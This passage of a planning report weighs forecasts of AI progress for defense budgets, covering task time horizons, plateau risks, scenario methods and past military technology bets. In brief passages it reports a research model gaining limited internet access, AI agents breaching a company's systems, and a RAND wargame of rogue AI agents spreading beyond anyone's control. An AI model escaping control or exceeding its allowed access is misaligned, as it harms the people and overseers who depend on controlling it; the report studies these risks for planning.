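Sarma and colleagues think the agreement among methods strengthens the evidence. It is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be, because the forecasters all watched the same models come out. The dates also depend heavily on the question asked. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Planners will get more useful answers by asking about the specific ability a plan depends on, such as detecting a submarine, than by asking about AGI.

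Better questions would not settle everything, because experts disagree about whether current methods will be enough if companies add more computing power, how quickly new abilities will spread through the economy, and how much research will speed up once AI does most of it. According to Sarma and colleagues, people in the same organization who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. This is deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Averaging their forecast dates could give a year that hardly any of them think is right.

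In their review, Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, and they chose not to work out a long stagnation in detail. A planner who starts from this review therefore has to add a scenario in which progress plateaus. Language models drafted most of the review's text, with the researchers directing and checking the work.

The high end has moved closer since April. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for the military news site Defense One, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop. That date is the early end of a range, so a five-year plan should cover the possibility without budgeting as if it were the expected case.

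### Measuring task length

Much of the argument about speed turns on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records their times. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

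p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and later about every four months. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put the latest doubling time at 3.6 months and the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, citing The Information. On this measure, progress matched the faster of RAND's two trend lines.

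The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results with different treatments of the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to show where its limit lay. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

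Some doublings of AI's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### Why averages mislead a military buyer

The agents' record inside OpenAI is less impressive. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models. That 54-point gap is more than twice the 23-point gain from March to October.

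The spread is wider still outside software. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models saw poorly. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a general-purpose language model, but too unreliable for military work such as carrying ammunition.

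Models also lag on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of ability, met the group's standard for its own employees.

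Even when an index ranks two models correctly overall, a buyer who relies on that ranking can choose the wrong one for a particular task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scores GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable leads on software engineering, 167 to 164.

Military buyers also need far more than 50% reliability. If b in the curve above were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 98% horizon of 49 minutes. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Nobody has built that test, so the 99% horizon, which is the figure commanders most need, hasn't been measured.

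Failures also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. Buying more copies of the model or trying again would not help with the tasks it always fails. An enemy who discovered which tasks those were could present them on purpose, and the average from peacetime testing would then be a very poor guide to the model's performance.

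### Sixty months of doubling

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(60/d) over a 60-month budget plan. The horizon at the end of the plan depends heavily on d, and also on where AI stands today. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, so the OpenAI figure must have been about 12 minutes. The table starts from each of these figures and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. The 12-month doubling time is an allowance for a slowdown, not a measured trend.

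| Doubling time | Growth over 60 months | From 26.7 hours | From 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 32,800 times | About 440 working years | About 3 working years |
| 7 months | About 380 times | About 5 working years | About 2 working weeks |
| 12 months | 32 times | About 5 working months | About 6 hours |
| 7 months, stopping after one year | About 3.3 times | About 2 working weeks | About 40 minutes |

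A 440-year task is longer than any one person could work, so the top figure means only that the measure would stop being meaningful well before 2032. METR warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained and most long projects require people to work together.

Two cells are more useful to compare because they hold almost the same answer. A planner who trusts the benchmarks and expects a stall after one year arrives at tasks of about two weeks, as does a planner who trusts the company data and expects seven-month doubling for all five years. People with very different forecasts of AI progress could therefore agree on what to buy, if they first noticed that they also disagree about what AI can do now.

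Naam's factor of 133 probably overstates the gap, because it compares OpenAI's agents with the estimated frontier. When Naam matched the models, the factor was 33, which is still five doublings, or about three years at the seven-month rate. Critics objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts, so the last column may be too generous.

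### What could cause a plateau

AI has advanced fastest on problems with a clear right answer, partly because companies can train models on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration that seems to date from the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but it cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. An intelligence service that needs AI to weigh ambiguous reports could therefore face a plateau while mathematics scores kept rising. Some researchers expect a broader limit. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. Progress since 2022, when LeCun proposed an alternative, has weakened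 his argument more for software than for robots.

Chips and electricity could also run short. The computing used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. At that rate, a model trained five years from now would need between about 1,000 and 7,800 times as much computing as one trained today. Better chips would supply some of it, but companies would have to build more chip factories, data centers and power plants for the rest, which takes years. Unless training becomes much more efficient, slower growth by 2032 seems more likely than five more years at the old pace.

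Investors may also stop funding AI. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) describes worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the pace of data center construction. Share prices are a poor guide to next year's models, because companies have already ordered much of the equipment. According to Xinhua, Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, reported later that month that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. But if investors did withdraw, the loss of funding would probably begin to affect new models in the middle of the budget plan, and Washington would struggle to make up the difference. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts private American investment in AI at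 more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025.

Politicians or AI companies might decide to slow progress. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such waits would delay progress but not end it. If they added up to a year, a seven-month doubling would still produce about 116-fold growth over five years, instead of 380-fold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Reason covered in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026),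 would go much further, but Congress has not passed it. A long pause that bound only American companies would stall the AI available to the Pentagon while its rivals could still make surprising advances.

### What could cause a surprise

The most discussed route to faster progress is AI that speeds up AI research. METR spent months examining this at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at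 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success. Faster researchers also don't speed up a laboratory by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments to finish. If waiting took up half of a project, making the other half 1.8 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.3 times faster.

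If progress doubled in speed, a seven-month doubling time would fall to 3.5 months. That is close to the 3.6 months in the latest METR data, which may already include some of the speedup, so a planner should not halve the 3.6-month figure without further evidence.

A new method could have a similar result. Someone extrapolating in 2023 would have missed the acceleration that followed reasoning models. The next method might remove a weakness that a plan relies on, such as clumsy robots, or achieve the same results with much less computing. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Anyone who treats that gap as the size of the American lead is assuming that good models will still take a lot of computing to train.

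A rival could also skip the research. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copied the file could run the model without training it. With ordinary customer access, a company can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, though the copy is usually worse. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) describes how a security startup's agents entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, though they did not reach the weights. A successful theft would not change any measure of the frontier, because the best model would be no better than before. But another country would have that model overnight, and its use of the model would be limited mainly by how many chips it had.

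### Forecasters have missed in both directions

Some AI pioneers expected progress far too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalog, includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The catalog lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often predictions failed.

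Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most, and AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

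In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, for example, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*.

Eighteen months of underestimates are a better reason to widen the range at both ends than to move every forecast earlier. Forecasters adjust after a miss, and they may now overshoot.

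### From the laboratory to the unit

To predict what AI soldiers will have, planners need to estimate the fielding lag as well as laboratory progress. With a lag of three years, units can rely at best on what laboratories could do three years ago. If the time horizon of laboratory AI doubles every seven months, the time horizon of the units' AI is about 1/35 as long. If it doubles every four months, the units' is 1/512 as long. Faster progress therefore widens the gap between the laboratory and the field, even when both are improving.

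Hegseth's 30-day rule shortens only the delivery of the model. Staff still have to connect it to military data on secure networks and put it through test and evaluation, the military's formal check that a system works and is safe. Units then have to learn when to distrust it. Sarma and colleagues note that factories that adopted electricity took two to four decades to show productivity gains across the sector, though they expect software to spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A tool for drafting letters may spread that quickly, but a drone that finds its way through jamming will spread at a pace closer to that of factory electrification because it needs new hardware and live trials.

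The lag also hides a plateau. If progress in laboratories stalled at the end of 2027 and fielding took three years, units would keep receiving better AI until the end of 2030. Officers would report steady improvement for most of the budget plan, even though the progress that the next plan depended on had already stopped.

A planner should assume different delays between an AI advance and its military use at the two ends of the range. The low end combines an early stall in AI progress with the Pentagon's usual delays. The high end combines fast progress with a rival that gains a pure software ability, such as codebreaking, and can field it with little delay. Each ability also needs its own range. For finding flaws in computer networks, the low end might be slightly better than the models of late 2026, and the high end is best left open. For a robot that carries ammunition over rough ground,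 the low end is that soldiers still carry the ammunition themselves in 2032.

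## Turning the range into scenarios

Planners need more than a range for each ability to decide what to buy. AI that finds flaws in computer networks may be cheap and common by 2032, but its effect on a plan depends on whether China gets it in the same month or three years later, and on whether American companies will sell it to the Pentagon. In scenario planning, planners write short accounts of several futures that combine such factors differently, and ask how the same plan would do in each.

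Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* traces scenario planning to RAND after the Second World War, where the strategist Herman Kahn refined it. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so planners had no history to learn from. Scenarios could give them what Kahn called "ersatz experience" (Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). According to opanalytics.ca's *Scenarios*, Shell's planners had watched for a Soviet reformer like Gorbachev, and the company did so well with scenarios that other companies copied it. The Pentagon has had a formal process, called Support for Strategic Analysis, since 2002 (Fitzsimmons, *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, 2019).

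Most versions have four steps. First, planners choose a few questions, called axes, that matter a great deal to the plan and that nobody can yet answer. Each has two or more possible answers. Second, they combine the answers in every possible way, so that they can't skip a future just because they dislike it. Third, they describe each resulting world. Fourth, they test the plan in each one, noting where it fails and what would prevent the failure.

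The number of possible futures grows quickly, since k questions with two answers each produce 2^k combinations. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how British officials dealt with this in 2023, when five questions about AI gave them 32 combinations, too many to work with. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. But a vote can also remove a future because the voters find it dull, such as one in which AI progress plateaus.

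### Eight worlds and one policy

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", whether rivals will find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They keep every combination of answers, which gives eight worlds. The last four all contain a capability plateau, because in them AI is impressive but uneven and its progress stops "at least for a while".

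The table gives their advice on two policies. Export controls here are mainly limits on selling China advanced chips and the tools for making them.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Spending on frontier AI | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project | As tight as officials can enforce |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | High, without national mobilization | No specific advice |
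| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | High, with equal attention to defenses | Buy time at best |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Some case for holding back, at a risk | No specific advice |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Substantial, but below emergency levels | Useful if they don't hinder deployment abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Room to put safety and broad benefits first | No specific advice |
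| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Enough to match or beat China's pace | Little benefit, possibly some harm |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | In line with expected revenue | No specific advice |

In World One a narrow lead could be decisive, so controls that delay China by some months are worthwhile even if they have serious drawbacks. In World Seven China can copy American models anyway, and the advantage goes to the country whose systems the rest of the world adopts, so strict controls could hinder American sales. In World Three the value of controls depends on why copying is easy. If China has built its own advanced chips, controls on American ones are essentially useless. If it is stealing or distilling models, it still needs chips to run the copies, and controls slow it down. Two officials who disagree about export controls might therefore agree about what to do in every world and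 disagree only about which world they are in. Sullivan and Feldman think many arguments about AI policy are like this.

They discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. This leaves a gap, because they also expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first, and Washington would need longer than that to negotiate controls with its allies. Worlds Two and Four look more like early stages of Worlds One and Three than separate futures, so a planner who expected either one would still want the controls ready.

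Policy also affects where the world falls on this axis, because export controls are meant to make catching up harder. Sullivan and Feldman accept this and treat the effect as marginal. The British officials avoided the problem by leaving any new action by their own government out of their scenarios. This makes the scenarios better for testing a policy but less realistic.

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick the likeliest world as a base case and check each policy against it. Officials should then find ways to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and ask which policies work in several worlds and which they could reverse. This second stage matters more than it may seem. Suppose a planner is 70% sure of each of the three answers. If the answers are independent, the chance that the base case is right is

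0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

If the three answers were independent, the planner would have to be almost 80% sure of each to have even odds of getting all three right. They are not really independent, since a Chinese government that saw superintelligence coming would be more likely to race, but a base case that rests on three guesses will still usually be less certain than any one of them.

A defense planner can test Hegseth's memo against the same worlds. His 30-day clause depends on the best models being public, so it would fail in World One, where a lead is worth most, if the government put the leading laboratories under military secrecy. The eight worlds leave out how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which such a planner also needs to consider. Adding that as a fourth question would make 16 worlds.

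### Where two official sets put the floor

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, builds four scenarios along a single axis, the speed of progress. It illustrates each with a rule for the time horizon at 50% success. In software, the rules start from a horizon of a little over two hours that doubled every seven months.

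In "Progress Stalls", the horizon doubles once more and stops, so AI in 2030 can do software tasks of about four hours. Companies keep finding uses for it, but the models are much like those of 2025. The paper compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots because drag and the sound barrier made flying faster impractical. In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. Over five years, the horizon would double just under five times, growing about 28-fold, compared with 380-fold if progress continued at the old rate.

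In "Progress Accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

The rule implies infinitely many doublings in less than six years, so nobody could use it as a literal forecast. Hobbs and colleagues stop counting at month-long tasks and call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the one before, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. Small changes in an assumption nobody can check therefore move the high end by seven years.

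The low end had a different problem, which is that for software it was already out of date when the paper came out in February 2026. The paper uses information up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science puts METR's software horizon for February 2026 at 12 hours, three times the level at which the OECD's stall scenario holds until 2030. By November it was about a working week. Progress can still stall, but in software it can no longer stall at the 2025 level, so a plan's low-end scenario has to start from what AI can do on the day the planner signs it.

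Britain's updated scenarios, from June 2026, set a higher minimum for AI progress. The five scenarios cover three speeds of progress, and even the lowest capability score means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of mid-2026. Officials renamed the slowest scenario from "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because they thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's November figure is already close to that length, although on tidier tasks and at only 50% success. For software, Slow Burn therefore now resembles a stall that begins immediately, which its designers did not intend.

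A second British scenario, "Open Frontier", has the same low capability score as Slow Burn but a much more dangerous outcome. Models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, many countries compete at the frontier, and attackers generally outpace defenders, who generally keep up in Slow Burn. A military planner could make both kinds of error here, by failing to anticipate a plateau in what the best AI can do and misjudging who has it. The Government Office for Science also warns that slow progress could leave institutions unready for a later breakthrough, so a planner who has correctly spotted a plateau should keep watching for its end.

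Neither team assigned probabilities to its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to rule out any of their four futures. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", but all found a wide range of outcomes plausible. The British team treated likelihoods as outside the scope of its work.

Officials who use the scenarios must decide which ones to take seriously. Britain's health department treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and tested its policies against only the three faster scenarios, because it thought the important question for health care was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That is defensible for a department that mainly wants to find pressures on the system. But the department had in effect given the two slow scenarios no weight, and nobody had to defend that weighting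 because no probabilities had been written down. A defense ministry that did the same would test its plans against surprises but not against a plateau in AI progress.

### A crisis meeting in two hours

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises add the time pressure and disagreement of a real decision, which written scenarios leave out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people with relevant careers or knowledge play a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players get a briefing on a crisis, argue about what to recommend, and then receive news that changes the problem. They need no preparation and finish in two hours, so RAND can repeat each scenario with different people.

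RAND's researchers doubt that Washington will settle AI policy in advance and expect it to develop through crises. They therefore put players through invented crises to learn what the players wish they had known or built beforehand.

In the game Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times for the report, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer networks. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Smith and colleagues report that the players asked for ways to analyze an unfamiliar AI quickly, infrastructure with secure backups, and a response plan written before the attack. Many thought a rogue AI attack on this scale might be nearly impossible to respond to once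 it had begun.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a slower crisis. Intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government help. Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, including steps that could destabilize relations with China. Players more worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a third scenario, about AI and biological threats, in which the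 proposals included better disease surveillance and monitoring of how dangerous abilities spread.

Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours in about the first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. The exercises are good at revealing questions that officials can't answer. They are weaker evidence about what to buy, because players can ask for a capability without paying for it or giving anything up, and because the researchers choose the crisis. All three of these scenarios are about AI that turns out powerful. A plateau would be hard to play in this "day after" format because no single event would prompt an emergency meeting, even if a third model in a row failed to improve at sorting intelligence reports. An exercise about a plateau would have to start later, for example with a commander who must fight next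 month with autonomous aircraft that don't work and too few trained pilots.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Evidence on whether scenarios improve defense planning is thin, partly because nobody can run the same plan twice, once with scenarios and once without. The Pentagon's record is mixed. Fitzsimmons concludes that scenario analysis has been most effective in developing particular capabilities and programs but has fallen short in shaping strategy and the overall makeup of forces.

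Fitzsimmons traces the failure to how large organizations make decisions. The likely reason is that official scenarios become part of the budget fight. If a scenario determines how many ships the Navy can justify, the Navy will argue over every detail of it, and so will its rivals for the money. Once they have agreed, changing the scenario reopens all their budgets, so they leave it unchanged even as the world changes. This is a serious weakness in planning for AI. The OECD's floor for software was out of date the month it was published, and a scenario that took the services two years to negotiate would be even more outdated.

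Defenders of the method reply that a department without scenarios still plans for a future, usually one that resembles the present. War on the Rocks calls this the "default picture" and recommends scenarios to break it and to counter groupthink. This argument supports writing scenarios but does little to justify making them official. A small team that rewrote its scenarios every few months, with no budget attached to any of them, would keep most of the benefit and give the services less to fight over.

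Scenarios can also distort judgment. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because two events can never be more likely together than one of them is alone:

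P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The added detail supplied a cause and made the story easier to believe. Every sentence in a scenario has the same effect. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, may seem almost inevitable, but it has only a 33% chance of coming true. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock found that after experts worked through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

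In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the research institute CIGI spent a day on AI scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging ones, partly on the grounds that they are increasingly plausible. That may be sound advice, but a day spent imagining such futures would make them feel more plausible whether or not they were, which matters when the exercise ends in a recommendation.

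Kahn might have answered that people need vividness when they refuse to think about an event at all. Planners can use vivid stories without letting them sway their estimates if they write down the probability of a bare outcome, such as "no improvement in military image analysis for three years", before anyone turns it into a story. They can also give the plateau scenario as many characters and incidents as the takeoff scenario, so that dullness does not count against it.

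Peter Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) go further in *A Better Crystal Ball* and propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Axios reports that they think scenarios are often too broad to be useful, and forecasts too narrow. Under their proposal, planners would write the scenarios and then find clusters of short-term questions whose answers would show which future is approaching. Forecasters would put probabilities on those questions.

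For example, suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that catching up is easy. They ask whether a Chinese laboratory will match the best American model within six months of its release. They judge this 80% likely if catching up is easy and 30% likely if it is hard. If it happens, the probability of the "easy" worlds becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

If it doesn't happen, the probability falls to 22%. Either outcome would change the value of export controls and would be known years before anyone knew whether AI had reached superintelligence.

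Many scenario planners object that there are too many possible futures to put odds on, and that one can speak only of what is plausible. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, describe this as the main divide between scenario planners and probabilistic forecasters. The objection is partly right under deep uncertainty, where the 80% and the 30% in the example are themselves guesses. But when Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to be only as precise as common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, the forecasts became less accurate. Events soon settled the questions in that study, so the result supports putting numbers on the six-month question but gives much weaker support for putting odds on World One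 in 2032.

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, recommends relying less on predictions of those long-range odds. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Driving in the Dark*, he argues that planners should prepare for several futures and favor systems they can adapt quickly when new information arrives. An aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot would be useful whether AI progress stalls or surprises planners, though it would probably cost more than an aircraft designed for only one of those outcomes.

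## What past technology bets show

An aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot is worth its extra cost only if forecasts go wrong often enough that someone needs both options. Past bets on military technology help planners judge how often that happens. Hindsight makes the losing bets look more foolish than they were. Judging them fairly means starting with what officials expected, then looking at what they committed and what they could fall back on.

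### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate about sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted to read Soviet science and spent roughly $20 million on machine translation research over the next decade.

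The agencies then sought outside advice from ALPAC, a committee led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report for the National Academy of Sciences, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to do so soon. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and translating this way took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

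When the research failed, the agencies lost little except the money spent on it, because they had kept their translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. This surplus served as an unplanned hedge. It also weakened the original case for the research, since the committee could not see why agencies wanted to mechanize a small trade that already had too many workers.

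The government then came close to the opposite mistake. Some of the academy's reviewers feared that officials would read the report as a reason to stop all research on computers and language. Pierce therefore recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the basic science, at four or five centers. That would have kept open the option of returning to translation later. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects. Pangeanic, a translation company, thinks the report's effect has been exaggerated, because some work continued. In 1970 the Air Force began using Systran, a new system for translating Russian, and kept it for decades. ALPAC was right about the near future, but its finding was a poor guide to how long the plateau would last.

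### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, made a larger bet on AI in *Strategic Computing* (October 1983). The plan proposed to spend about $600 million over five years and set three military goals. A driverless vehicle would travel up to 50 kilometers cross-country at up to 60 km/h. A "pilot's associate" would take over routine cockpit work and warn of failures. A third system would help manage battles for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. DARPA expected the underlying technology to emerge within a decade.

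The plan was unusually open about the technology it lacked. The vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, about 250 to 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that the most powerful conventional computers managed. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take 12 to 18 years, until between 1995 and 2001. DARPA hoped to beat that trend with machines that ran many processors at once. The computers also had to shrink to fit in 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

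Time described an early version of the vehicle that mistook shadows for logs and got confused at intersections. By 1987 it could follow a road at about 20 km/h, but off the road it moved at walking pace. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) still counts it as a major advance in outdoor robotics. The pilot's associate ran in simulators, but the Air Force never fielded it. The naval project did better, giving staff at Pacific Fleet headquarters a working prototype that tracked the readiness of ships. DARPA spent about $1 billion before the program ended in 1993. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a DARPA-sponsored 132-mile desert race, and the winner averaged about 31 km/h. DARPA had forecast the ability correctly but expected it more than ten years too soon.

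DARPA hedged well in how it divided the money. Of the $295 million planned for the first three years, only 16% was for the three military applications. The rest paid for chips, software, shared computers and management, much of which would be useful even if the vehicle never drove off-road. DARPA left later budgets open until it saw how the work was going, and said it might replace the land vehicle with an underwater one. The armed services had not given up any scouts or pilots in expectation of success.

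### Future Combat Systems, 1999 to 2009

The Army committed far more to its own forecast. In October 1999 its chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, set a goal of moving a brigade, a unit of several thousand soldiers, anywhere in the world within four days. The Army planned to do this with Future Combat Systems (FCS), a family of light vehicles, robots, drones and sensors on one network. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)*, FCS was to replace the Abrams tank and the Bradley fighting vehicle, with the first unit equipped in 2011, and help transform the whole Army by 2032.

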